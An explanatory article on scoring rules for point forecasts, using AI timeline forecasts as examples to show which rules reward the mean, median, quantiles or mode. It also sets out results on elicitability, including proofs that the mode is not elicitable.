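# Scoring rules and the choice between mean, median and mode in AI forecasts

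## What are the mean, median and mode of a forecast?

A forecast of an uncertain quantity can be a probability distribution over all possible outcomes or a single number. Forecasts about artificial intelligence often reach the public as single numbers, such as the year in which AI will match human experts or the percentage chance of a catastrophe. A single number usually summarises a range of possibilities, and a forecaster can choose it in several ways. The best-known choices are the mean (the average outcome, weighted by probability), the median (the outcome with a 50% chance on either side) and the mode (the single most likely outcome). All three are equal on a symmetrical bell curve, but forecasts of when something will happen are seldom symmetrical, and the three can then differ by years.

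Statisticians have studied the choice between mean, median and mode mainly through scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a forecast once the outcome is known. Weather services, economists and online forecasting sites all use them. A forecaster who wants a good grade has a reason to report whichever number is likely to score best, so the formula can affect what the public reads even if nobody mentions the formula.

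### Beliefs, point forecasts and scores

Suppose a forecaster is unsure how many years will pass before an AI system reaches some milestone. Her *belief distribution* is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible arrival dates. It can be written as a cumulative probability, F(t), which is the chance that the milestone arrives within t years and climbs from zero as t increases. It can also be written as a density, f(t), which is the rate at which F is climbing at t. The area under the density curve between two dates is the probability that the milestone arrives between them. A density is a probability per unit of time, so a density of 0.13 per year means a chance of roughly 13% over a one-year window and about 1% over a one-month window.

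A *point forecast* is one number that a forecaster reports in place of the whole distribution, and a *summary* is the rule that turns the distribution into that number (statisticians call it a "functional"). When the forecast is about when an event will happen, the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The median is also called the 50% quantile, and the 10% quantile is the date by which that chance is 10%. The mean is the average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability. The mode is the date with the highest probability density, though AI forecasters often give it as a whole year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines "modal year" as the year its members think most likely for a milestone, and "median arrival date" as the time by which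 the chance of arrival is 50%.

A scoring rule for point forecasts takes the forecast and the outcome and returns a penalty, so lower is better. Absolute error is the distance between the two, and squared error is that distance multiplied by itself. The forecaster doesn't know the outcome when she reports, but she can calculate her *expected score*, the average penalty over her own belief distribution. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) gives an example in which a project will take half a week, one week or two weeks, each equally likely. The median is one week and the mean is 7/6 weeks, or about 1.17. A developer who reports one week will be off by half a week, by nothing or by a whole week, so her expected absolute error is half a week. The best report can differ between scoring rules. Reporting the mean minimises expected squared error, and reporting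 the median minimises expected absolute error.

For this reason, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting argued in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that it makes little sense to request a point forecast without specifying the kind and then grade it by an arbitrary formula. Whoever requests the forecast should either disclose the scoring rule beforehand or name the summary they want and grade it with a rule that fits.

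### An example with three answers

From here on, the example is a hypothetical forecast that follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time until the milestone follows a bell curve. The median is 5 years, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, written σ, is 1. The milestone therefore has about a 68% chance of arriving within a factor of 2.72 of the median, or between 1.8 and 13.6 years from now.

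| Summary | Formula | Years from now | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 5 × e^(−σ²) | 1.84 | 16% |
| Median | 5 | 5.00 | 50% |
| Mean | 5 × e^(σ²/2) | 8.24 | 69% |

The same forecast can therefore be correctly summarized as "in about two years" (the mode), "in five years" (the median) or "in about eight years" (the mean). But a reader who takes the mode as the date by which the milestone will probably have arrived is badly wrong, because the forecaster puts the chance of arrival by then at about one in six.

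The late dates make the mean large. The latest tenth of the outcomes, those beyond 18 years, contribute 39% of it. If the forecaster moved those outcomes from 30 years away to 300, the mean would jump and the median would stay the same. But means have a practical advantage, because the means of several tasks sum to the mean of their total. Bernhardsson takes three tasks in a row, each with a median of 1 week and a σ of 1. Each has a mean of 1.65 weeks, and these sum correctly to 4.95. The medians sum to 3, but the median of the total is 3.98, so a planner who adds medians will underestimate it.

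The mode is the least stable of the three. In the example, the arrival has a 12.6% chance of coming in the second year from now and a 12.5% chance of coming in the third, so a tiny change of opinion could move the mode from one year to the other. The mode also depends on the scale of the time axis. If the forecaster plots the same beliefs on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the waiting time by a fixed factor, the curve becomes a symmetrical bell that peaks at 5 years. The median is 5 years on either axis.

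### Why arrival dates lean late

Statisticians call a distribution with a long tail of large values *right-skewed*. Arrival dates tend to have this shape, whether or not they are lognormal, because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but has no limit on how late it may come. Bernhardsson makes the same point about the time software tasks take, which is "bounded by 0, but unbounded in the other direction". A task can finish early by at most its whole estimated time, but it can overrun by many times that amount.

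The factors that affect a delay can also multiply. Suppose a milestone would normally take five years, and that funding, the supply of chips and the difficulty of the research could each double or halve the wait. If all three go well, it arrives in seven and a half months. If all three go badly, it takes 40 years. Both differ from five years by a factor of eight, but the first is about four years earlier and the second is 35 years later. When many independent factors multiply in this way, the logarithm of the waiting time is the sum of their logarithms. Sums of many small terms tend towards a bell curve, so the waiting time itself tends towards a lognormal distribution.

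A forecaster who suspects that present methods will stall also has to leave some probability on dates decades away, because she knows of no date by which the missing idea must be found.

Records of finished projects show a similar skew. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) uses construction data in which a lognormal describes the delays of individual activities better than the triangular and beta distributions of older planning methods. In a set of software tasks that Bernhardsson found online, the median ratio of actual to estimated time was 1 and the mean ratio was 1.81. The example lognormal, with a σ of 1, is slightly less skewed, with a mean 1.65 times its median. Bernhardsson warns that this is a single dataset, and the curve that fitted it best had a tail so heavy that its mean was infinite. These were also tasks that somebody knew how to plan, so they are only a loose guide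 to new inventions.

AI forecasters do draw curves of this shape. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord discusses a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for forecasting early dates, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo puts the chance of arrival by then at only 27%. The median is 2030, and the range from the 10% to the 90% quantile runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Forecasters agree less on the formula for the curve. In a LessWrong thread, *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?*, one contributor called the lognormal "a good first guess" whose tails are too small at both ends, and others preferred a mixture of several lognormals or a different family. A forecast also doesn't have to be skewed towards late dates. Someone who expects progress to depend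 on a burst of investment that ends on a known date could reasonably hold a curve with two humps, and the mode, median and mean may then not fall in their usual order.

### If the milestone may never come

Under the lognormal forecast, the milestone is certain to arrive eventually. Many forecasters would not assume this, because an unrelated catastrophe could end AI research, or governments could ban it permanently. Suppose the forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance and keeps the lognormal for the other 90%. Her cumulative probability of arrival then levels off at 90%.

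Medical statisticians have long used this construction for patients, some of whom are cured and never relapse. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) writes the chance that the event has not happened by time t as

S(t) = (1 − p) + p · S_u(t),

where p is the share of patients who will have the event at some point and S_u is the ordinary curve for that share. In the AI example p is 0.9. A cure model describes proportions in a population, whereas an AI milestone happens once or not at all, so the 10% here is a degree of belief. The arithmetic is the same. The missing 10% needs somewhere to go if the probabilities are to add up to one, and *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) shows that a single extra point at infinity is enough.

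A 10% chance that the event never happens makes the mean wait infinite, and so would a chance of one in a million. The median rises only slightly, to 5.75 years, where the original lognormal reaches 50/90, or 55.6%. With a 30% chance of "never", the median would be 8.8 years, and at 50% or more there would be no finite median either.

The mode, which is the most likely date, stays at 1.84 years because reducing the density by a tenth everywhere doesn't move its peak. If the forecaster instead lists her beliefs by whole years and adds "never" as an entry, the second year is still the most likely at 11.3%, slightly ahead of "never" at 10%. If the chance of "never" were 12%, it would be the most likely entry.

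A forecaster who still wants a mean can average over only the cases in which the milestone arrives. This conditional mean is 8.24 years, as before. *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) uses the same quantity to compare groups of patients, and pairs it with the probability of a cure. The second number matters because the conditional mean would still be 8.24 years if the chance of "never" rose from 10% to 90%.

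### What people mean by a "two-year timeline"

In conversation, people rarely say which of these they mean. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short LessWrong post from April 2026, discusses how to interpret "a two-year timeline", a phrase common among people who follow AI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The writer first took the phrase to refer to a mean, then noticed that any probability of AGI never arriving makes the mean infinite or undefined. That left the median and the mean conditional on AGI arriving. The writer guessed that most people intend the median, since forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold use it when they define their terms, but allowed that some speakers have no particular summary in mind. A reader replied that they usually think of the mode, which makes timelines sound shorter.

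How much hangs on this is easy to work out if the speaker's beliefs have the same shape as the example, with a σ of 1 and no chance of "never":

| If "two years" is the | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance of arrival within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mode | 2.00 | 5.44 | 8.96 | 16% |
| median | 0.74 | 2.00 | 3.30 | 50% |
| mean | 0.45 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 69% |

Two people may therefore both say "two years" when their medians differ by a factor of more than four, or seem to disagree when they hold the same beliefs. Ord thinks that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as roughly three to five years, and that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

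Professionals can also be unclear about which of these they mean. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he and his co-authors had based their scenario AI 2027 on what they thought most likely, and that for the dates one could debate whether this meant "the median or the mode or whatever". In *Communication of software cost estimates* (2014), Jørgensen had 423 software developers estimate the hours needed for four pieces of work and then asked what they had meant by an estimate. Some 37% had meant the hours needed if there were no major problems, 27% the most likely number, 9% a number they were unlikely to exceed, and only 5% the median. The remaining 22% found it hard to say or meant something else. The list of answers did not include the mean. Developers within the same company differed about as widely, so a manager could not have corrected for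 a company-wide convention.

The economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, whom Gneiting quotes, attribute the problem to how forecasts are requested. Forecasters are asked for their "best prediction" without being told what "best" means, so some may give a mean and others a median or a mode. A scoring rule defines "best", at least for a forecaster who knows the rule and cares about the score. The wording of a question can also define it, and a website that collects whole distributions may itself choose which of the three to show when it displays a single date.

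## Which number does each scoring rule reward?

A forecaster who knows the scoring rule can work out her best report in advance by finding the number with the lowest expected score. Statisticians call this number the "Bayes act" for the scoring rule, and for the common rules, finding it takes only a little algebra. Below, x is the reported number of years, Y is the uncertain outcome, y is the value Y turns out to have, and E is an average over the forecaster's beliefs.

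### Squared error and absolute error

Let m be the mean of Y. The error Y − x is the sum of Y − m and m − x, so squaring it and averaging gives

E(Y − x)² = E(Y − m)² + 2(m − x)·E(Y − m) + (m − x)².

The middle term is zero because Y equals m on average. E(Y − m)² is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and it doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports. The remaining term, (m − x)², is zero if she reports the mean and positive otherwise. In the lognormal example, with a median of 5 years and σ of 1, the best report under squared error is therefore the mean, 8.24 years.

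The same equation shows how much the expected squared error rises when a forecaster reports a number other than the mean. In the example, reporting the mean gives an expected squared error equal to the variance, about 117 squared years. Reporting the median of 5 instead adds 3.24², or 10.5, which is only 9% more. Luck would easily hide that difference over a handful of forecasts, so although squared error gives a forecaster a reason to report the mean, a judge can't quickly tell from the scores whether she has.

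For absolute error, suppose that she has settled on some date x and considers moving it one day later. If the milestone arrives before x, her date was already too late and the move adds a day to the error. If it arrives after x, the move takes a day off. The chance of arrival by x is F(x), so the move changes her expected error by

F(x) − (1 − F(x)) = 2F(x) − 1 days.

This is negative while F(x) is below one half, so she should keep moving the date later until she reaches the median. The calculation uses only the chance that the outcome falls on each side of x, not how far away it falls, so a longer tail of late dates doesn't move the median.

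### When being late costs more than being early

Absolute error treats a year too early and a year too late as equally bad, and a planner may see it differently. Take a hypothetical regulator who has to choose a date by which to be ready for the milestone. Each year of readiness before the milestone costs one unit, mostly in salaries for idle inspectors. Each year in which the milestone has arrived and the regulator is unprepared costs four. Moving the planned date later now adds costs at a rate of four units per year if the milestone comes first, and saves one unit per year if it doesn't. The two effects balance when

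4·F(x) = 1 − F(x),

which gives F(x) = 1/5. The best planning date is the 20% quantile, or 2.16 years from now in the example.

| Planned date | Years from now | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 8.2 |
| 20% quantile | 2.16 | 6.9 |
| Median | 5.00 | 9.2 |
| Mean | 8.24 | 15.8 |

A regulator who plans for the median pays a third more than necessary and would do better to prepare today. Planning for the mean more than doubles the cost.

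In general, if each year of being unprepared adds a loss of a and each year of being ready early adds a loss of b, the best date is the quantile at b/(a + b). When a is nine times b, this is the 10% quantile, 1.39 years away, and when the two are equal it is the median again. Two planners with the same beliefs can therefore be right to work towards different dates. A forecaster can't serve both with a single date, but could by publishing several quantiles.

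Statisticians usually write this rule as

S(x, y) = (1{x ≥ y} − α)(x − y),

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if the report is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2, a year too late costs 0.8 and a year too early costs 0.2, the regulator's four to one. The usual names for it are quantile loss and pinball loss.

Weather forecasters face a yes-or-no version of the same problem. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, consider a user who takes precautions only if the forecast exceeds a threshold, such as a dangerous wind speed. The penalty is α for a miss, 1 − α for a false alarm, and zero for a correct forecast. Reporting the α quantile is again optimal. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the forecaster should report the 80% quantile, a speed that the wind will probably stay below. A listener who mistakes this for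 her best guess will conclude that she consistently overestimates the wind.

### Errors measured in proportion

A two-year error seems worse for a milestone one year away than for one twenty years away, so many organisations measure errors relative to another quantity. The most common relative measure in business is the absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y, which divides the error by the outcome. Gneiting collected four surveys of business forecasters. Only 9% of respondents used this measure in the 1982 survey, but between 44% and 52% did in the other three, published between 1995 and 2007.

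This rule favours low reports. If a forecaster says eight years and the milestone arrives after one, she is off by 700%. If she says one year and it arrives after eight, she is off by 87.5%, and no report that is too early can be off by more than 100%. Dividing the absolute error by the outcome y gives each outcome a weight of 1/y, so the best report is the median of a reweighted distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y. For a lognormal, the reweighting shifts the bell curve of log time left by σ². The best report is then 5 × e^(−1), or 1.84 years, which is also the mode. The best report equals the mode for every lognormal, but the two can differ for other distributions.

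Dividing by the forecast instead, |x − y|/x, has the opposite effect. A forecast that is too late can't be off by more than 100%, but one that is too early can be off by any amount. The weight on each outcome is y, so the bell curve shifts to the right and the best forecast is 5 × e, or 13.6 years. The forecaster gives the milestone an 84% chance of arriving before then.

Another way to measure proportional errors is to square the difference between logarithms, (ln x − ln y)². The argument for squared error still applies, so the best ln x is the mean of ln Y. That mean is ln 5 in this example, so the best report is 5 years. This equals the median only because the distribution of ln Y is symmetric here.

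| Scoring rule | Formula | Best report (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − y)² | 8.24 |
| Absolute error | \|x − y\| | 5.00 |
| Squared error on log time | (ln x − ln y)² | 5.00 |
| Error as a share of the outcome | \|x − y\| / y | 1.84 |
| Error as a share of the forecast | \|x − y\| / x | 13.59 |
| Hit-or-miss, within one year either way | 0 or 1 | 2.09 |

The same belief distribution thus has five different best answers under six rules. The hit-or-miss score rewards the middle of the likeliest two-year window. The latest answer is more than seven times the earliest. A reader who saw the six reports without the rules would probably think they came from people who disagreed about AI.

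### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting ran a simulation to show how badly this can go if nobody matches the rule to the forecast. Three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset. Each value is the square of a random draw, Z, from a bell curve centred on zero, and the variance of the bell curve changes from day to day:

σ²(today) = 0.20·Z²(yesterday) + 0.75·σ²(yesterday) + 0.05.

A volatile day therefore tends to be followed by another. The values average 1 in the long run and are heavily right-skewed, with a median less than half the mean on any given day.

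The "statistician" knows this equation and the current variance, and she reports each day's true mean. The "optimist" reports 5 every day, and the "pessimist" reports 0.05. Gneiting later adds "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows but tailors his report to each rule. Their average penalties over 100,000 days were as follows:

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Share of outcome | Share of forecast |
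|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the original three forecasters, the statistician scores best only under squared error. The pessimist, who has no information and always forecasts the same number, beats her under absolute error. He also beats her, by a factor of 18, when the error is measured as a share of the outcome. The optimist beats her when the error is measured as a share of the forecast.

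She loses because she reports the mean under rules that reward other numbers. Under absolute error, Mr. Bayes reports the median, which is 0.455 times her number. When the error is divided by the forecast, he reports 2.366 times her number. When the error is divided by the outcome, no report is best, because the asset's value is so often close to zero that a smaller report always does better. Mr. Bayes therefore reports 0.0000000001, which is off by almost exactly 100% every day, and scores 1.00.

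The set-up is extreme, and under a symmetric distribution the statistician would have won on absolute error too. But Mr. Bayes cuts the average absolute error from 0.97 to 0.86 without learning anything new about the asset. Taggart and Loveday make the same point about weather models. When developers tune or select a system by its score, the score can improve because the system's forecasts are better informed, or because they have shifted towards whatever the score rewards.

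### Directives and consistent scores

Gneiting proposes two remedies. One is to announce the scoring rule in advance, which lets every forecaster act as Mr. Bayes did. The other is to tell forecasters which summary to report, an idea that goes back to the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Harald Daan in 1985. They called this instruction a "directive", with "forecast the expected (or mean) value of the variable" as their example, and called a scoring rule consistent with a directive if a forecaster gets her best expected score by following it.

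Either remedy makes the forecaster's task clear, but asking for a mean also lets anyone who quotes the number label it as one. Someone who sees only "8.24 years" and doesn't know the scoring rule can't tell that it is a mean. Some requests also set goals that no single set of estimates can meet. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including squared error and percentage error, and Gneiting says it is impossible to minimise both with one set of estimates. He recommends that forecasting competitions with several rules let entrants submit a different number for each.

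Official forecasters have also worked without either kind of guidance. In Australia, the Bureau of Meteorology asked its staff for point forecasts of variables such as the daily maximum temperature, with no policy on which point forecast it wanted, according to Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*. When the bureau wanted to compare its human forecasters with an automated system, a team had to choose a scoring rule after the fact, and started from what the public seemed to mind:

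- Five forecasts that are each one degree off are better than four perfect forecasts and one that is four degrees off. Average absolute error ranks these the wrong way round, at 1 against 0.8.
- A nine-degree error and a perfect forecast are better than an eight-degree error and a four-degree error, because the public is about equally annoyed by eight degrees and nine. Average squared error ranks these the wrong way round, at 40.5 against 40.

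The team chose Huber loss, which squares small errors and grows linearly for large ones, and set the changeover at three degrees. This rule fits both preferences and rewards a summary somewhere between the median and the mean. By choosing it, the bureau also chose a summary that few members of the public have heard of. In the lognormal example, with a changeover at three years, the best report would be about 5.3 years.

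The formal definition of consistency follows Murphy and Daan's idea closely. Write T for a summary and T(F) for its value when the forecaster's belief distribution is F. A scoring rule S is *consistent* for T if

E S(T(F), Y) ≤ E S(x, Y)

for every possible report x and every belief distribution F under consideration, where each average is over F. It is *strictly consistent* if the two sides are equal only when x = T(F), so that every other report does worse. A summary is *elicitable* if at least one scoring rule is strictly consistent for it. The economist Kent Osband developed the idea in a 1985 doctoral thesis on incentives for cost forecasts, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008.

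The phrase "under consideration" matters for AI milestones. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean only among distributions with a finite variance. A forecaster who gives "never" a 10% chance has an infinite expected squared error whatever date she reports, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer one date to another. The same is true of ordinary absolute error, even though her median is finite, at 5.75 years. A different rule from the same family can still reward her for reporting the median.

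### Every rule that rewards a mean or a quantile

Squared error is one of many rules that are consistent for the mean. The statistician Leonard Savage described the whole family in 1971. Under some smoothness conditions, a rule is consistent for the mean if and only if it has the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function (one that curves upwards) and φ′ is its slope. These are called Bregman functions. To picture one, draw the curve φ and the straight line that touches it at x. The penalty is the gap between the curve and the line at y. With φ(x) = x², the gap is y² − x² − 2x(y − x), which simplifies to (y − x)².

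It takes one line to show that they reward the mean. Because φ′(x) multiplies Y only once, averaging replaces Y with m in that term, and the expected penalty for reporting x exceeds the expected penalty for reporting m by

φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x).

This is the gap at x between the curve and the line that touches it at m. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so the gap is never negative. If φ is strictly convex, the gap is zero only at x = m.

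Some members of the family look nothing like squared error. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) gives the example φ(x) = −ln x, which produces a rule called QLIKE:

S(x, y) = y/x − ln(y/x) − 1.

QLIKE rewards the mean, 8.24 years in the example, even though it depends only on the ratio of the outcome to the forecast. Squared error on log time also depends only on that ratio, but it rewards the geometric mean.

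Even when everyone agrees to report means, the choice of scoring rule within this family can determine which forecaster ranks first. In Gneiting's simulation, squared error puts the pessimist ahead of the optimist by about 15 points. QLIKE reverses the order, also by about 15, because dividing by the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 makes the penalty large. Both rules would rank a forecaster who reports the true mean above these two, and they differ only in which mistake they penalize more. Real forecasters always make some mistakes, and Taggart notes that the choice between consistent rules can affect rankings in practice.

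For the α quantile, the consistent rules are the *generalised piecewise linear* functions, again under smoothness conditions:

S(x, y) = (1{x ≥ y} − α)(g(x) − g(y)),

where g is any function that never decreases. If g always increases and its expected value is finite, the rule is strictly consistent. Gneiting credits this result to Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000. With α = 1/2 and g(x) = x it is half the absolute error. With α = 1/2 and g(x) = ln x it is half the absolute error on log time, and the best report is still the median. A quantile depends only on the order of the outcomes, and g preserves the order. Means behave differently: taking logarithms before squaring moved the best report from 8.24 years to 5.

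### When the judge can't wait

This freedom to choose g solves a practical problem. In the lognormal example, there is a 24% chance that the milestone still won't have arrived when someone scores the AI forecasts in ten years. The scorer will then know only that it takes longer than ten years. Weather services have the same problem with floods. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, describe a system that forecasts river heights for the next 168 hours, so a flood beyond that point is just "more than 168 hours" away. They prove that a scorer in this position can still reward quantiles but cannot reward the mean.

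To reward the median, the judge can count every forecast and outcome later than ten years as exactly ten, then take the absolute error. This means choosing a g that rises until year ten and is flat afterwards. A forecaster with a median of 5 years should still report 5, and one with a median of 40 years can report any date past the cutoff. "Never" also counts as ten years, so the forecaster who gives it a 10% chance now has a good reason to report 5.75.

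The mean depends on what happens after the cutoff. Two forecasters can agree on the probability of everything the judge can observe by year ten and still have very different means, and the judge cannot distinguish their beliefs with any score based on those observations. A judge who caps the dates at ten and uses squared error will reward the mean of the capped outcomes, which is 5.6 years in the example, rather than the uncapped mean of 8.24. This is a strong practical reason to ask for medians or other quantiles in forecasts about distant milestones.

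### Summaries that no rule can reward

A judge might also ask a forecaster for the variance of her beliefs, to learn how uncertain she is. No scoring rule for a single number rewards an honest answer, because variance fails a condition that Osband found. If two belief distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of the two must also have that value.

To prove this, suppose that reporting t gives the lowest expected score under both F₀ and F₁. For someone who thinks F₀ is right with probability 1 − p and F₁ with probability p, the expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores under F₀ and F₁, weighted by those probabilities. Reporting t minimizes both expected scores, so it also minimizes their weighted average.

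Means and medians meet the condition, but variances don't. If two forecasters each put half their probability before 2032, so does anyone who splits her belief between them. But suppose one forecaster is certain that a milestone is two years away and another is certain that it is ten years away. Both forecasts have a variance of zero. A third person who gives each forecaster an even chance of being right has a forecast with a mean of six years and a variance of 16.

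The condition rules out other numbers that readers of AI forecasts might want. The sum of two different quantiles generally fails it, and so does the midpoint of a forecaster's 10% to 90% range, although a judge can reward each end of the range separately. The average of the latest tenth of the outcomes, which is 32 years in the example, also fails. Banks use a similar measure for extreme losses, called conditional value-at-risk or expected shortfall, and Gneiting calls its failure to meet the condition a challenge to their practice.

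When Gneiting wrote, it was not known whether every summary that meets Osband's condition is elicitable. In *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) showed that, under some technical assumptions, every such summary is elicitable if it changes continuously with the forecaster's beliefs. They also fixed an error in an earlier proof by Lambert, who with his colleagues had independently rediscovered several of Osband's results, as Finocchiaro and Frongillo recount in *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Real Properties*.

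Asking for more than one number often gets round the problem. The variance equals E(Y²) − m², and both E(Y²) and m are means, so a judge can score a forecaster's reports of those two and calculate the variance from them. It is also possible to score a reported mean x and a reported variance v together, with a rule such as

S = ln v + (y − x)²/v.

For any v, the best x is the mean, for the same reason as with squared error. With x set to the mean, the expected penalty is ln v plus the true variance divided by v, which is smallest when v equals the true variance. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces rules for the mean and variance together to Dawid and Sebastiani in 1999. Expected shortfall likewise becomes elicitable when the forecaster also reports the quantile at which the tail begins, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) explain in *Why scoring functions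 cannot assess tail properties*.

Reporting extra numbers doesn't make every summary elicitable. One example is the latest date at which a forecaster thinks the milestone could possibly arrive. It passes Osband's test, because mixing two beliefs with the same latest date leaves that date unchanged. But if one distribution ends in 2040 and another in 2060, any mixture of them ends in 2060, even if the second has a weight of one in a billion. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring rule can reward summaries that behave like this. Under mild assumptions, no finite set of supporting numbers makes them elicitable either, and a score for the whole distribution can't reliably separate forecasters who differ on them. A forecaster can add a one-in-a-billion chance of arrival in the year 3000 and barely change her expected score, so a judge has no effective way to penalise her for naming the wrong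 final date.

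## Can a scoring rule reward the mode?

A scoring rule can reward the mode when the possible outcomes form a list, such as calendar years. When the outcome can be any moment in time, no rule can do so in general, even if every forecaster's probability distribution is smooth and has a single peak. A judge can approximate such a rule by offering a prize for forecasts within some margin of the truth, but the best date to report then depends partly on the width of the margin.

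### When the outcomes form a list

Suppose a judge asks for the year in which a milestone will arrive and pays $100 for the right answer. The forecaster's expected prize is $100 times the probability of the year she names, so she should name the most likely year. In the lognormal example, that is the second year from now, at 12.6%. If "never" is also an allowed answer and she gives it a 12% chance, scaling down the other probabilities to make room leaves the second year at about 11.1%. She should then answer "never", even though she thinks the milestone will probably arrive.

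For a finite list of categories, the hit-or-miss score is essentially the only rule that rewards the mode, as Gneiting (2017) proved in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*. He assumes that a wrong answer never gets a smaller penalty than the right one. He also treats two rules as the same if they differ only in their units, or by an amount that depends on the outcome and not on the report. With two categories the proof is short. Let a mistaken "yes" carry a penalty of c and a mistaken "no" a penalty of 2 − c, and let p be the probability of yes. The expected penalties are c(1 − p) for saying yes and (2 − c)p for saying no, so yes is the better answer when p is above c/2. To reward the mode, that threshold must be one half, so c must be 1 and the two mistakes must carry equal penalties. Gneiting extends the argument to longer lists, where every mistake must carry the same penalty.

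A more forgiving rule, which penalizes near misses less than distant ones, can fail to reward the mode. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to arrival before 2030, 25% to the 2030s and 35% to 2040 or later, and loses one point for each category by which she misses. Her expected penalty is 0.95 points if she reports the earliest category, 0.75 for the middle one and 1.05 for the latest. Her best report is the 2030s, which she considers the least likely of the three. The rule rewards the median because it is absolute error applied to categories.

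In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) extended the uniqueness result to infinite lists of outcomes, such as whole numbers of years. The mode is unusual in having only one rule, since means and quantiles each have a large family. A judge who wants forecasters to report the mode has to penalize a miss of one year as much as a miss of thirty. Gneiting quotes textbook writers who would "be hard pressed to find an application" in which all errors are equally serious, and he suggests that practitioners work with the probabilities instead.

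### When the outcome can be any moment

The same prize fails in continuous time because the chance of naming the exact moment of arrival is zero, so every report has the same expected score. In 2009 Gneiting did not know whether another scoring rule could reward the mode. Osband's test did not rule one out, since mixing two beliefs that peak at the same date leaves the peak where it was. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, then proved that no such rule exists if forecasters may hold any belief that has a density.

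Heinrich's proof uses peaks that are high but contain almost no probability. Suppose the forecaster in the lognormal example adds a one-in-a-million chance that the milestone will arrive in a particular three-minute window 30 years from now. The density in that window is about 0.18 per year, higher than the 0.13 at the old peak, so her mode jumps from 1.84 years to 30. The change hardly affects the expected score of any report, so a rule that made 1.84 years the best report will generally still do so. If one in a million is too large for a particular rule, she can use a smaller probability and a shorter window.

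Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, showed that the mode can't be obtained indirectly from other reported numbers, however many there are, in the way the variance can be calculated from two means. Their result covers numbers defined by making some average equal zero, as the mean does for the error. These include quantiles and nearly every other summary in ordinary use, but exclude tricks such as encoding a whole distribution in the digits of one number.

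Their proof starts with a belief made of k + 2 separate humps of almost equal height, where k is the number of supporting reports. Holding all k reports fixed puts k linear constraints on the heights. If the tallest hump is left unchanged, there are k + 1 heights to adjust, so some combination of changes satisfies every constraint. Scaling up that change eventually makes a different hump the tallest, and because the humps began nearly level, this happens before any of them shrinks to zero. The original and altered beliefs produce identical reports but have different modes. Somebody who reads nine published quantiles of an arrival date therefore can't work out its mode without assuming a shape for the curve.

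Dearborn and Frongillo's proof used beliefs with more than one hump, so the mode might still have been elicitable among beliefs with a single peak. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, ruled this out, even for smooth curves. Their argument begins with a belief that is flat between 2030 and 2040. It has no single mode, but single-peaked curves with very gently sloping tops can come as close to it as one likes. One sequence of such curves can peak at 2032 and another at 2038. They then suppose that some scoring rule does reward the mode.

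1. Under every curve that peaks at 2032, reporting 2032 has a lower expected penalty than reporting 2038. Under every curve that peaks at 2038, the opposite holds. Both sequences approach the same flat belief, so under that belief the two reports must tie.
2. The reports also tie under a flat belief over any other interval that contains both dates. Their total penalties are equal over 2032 to 2038 and over 2032 to 2045, so by subtraction they are equal over 2038 to 2045. This works for every end date, which is possible only if the two reports receive the same penalty for almost every outcome after 2038. The same reasoning covers outcomes before 2032.
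3. Any two dates could replace 2032 and 2038. For a given outcome, then, all reports that are too early receive one penalty and all reports that are too late receive one penalty. If the outcome falls between 2032 and 2038, the earlier report is too early and the later one too late. Because the totals over every such interval are equal, these two penalties must be equal as well.

The rule now gives every report the same penalty for almost every outcome, so it can't reward one report over another. This argument doesn't apply to squared error because the means of both sequences approach 2035. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues covers only summaries that change continuously, so it doesn't apply to the mode, which can differ by six years between two almost identical beliefs.

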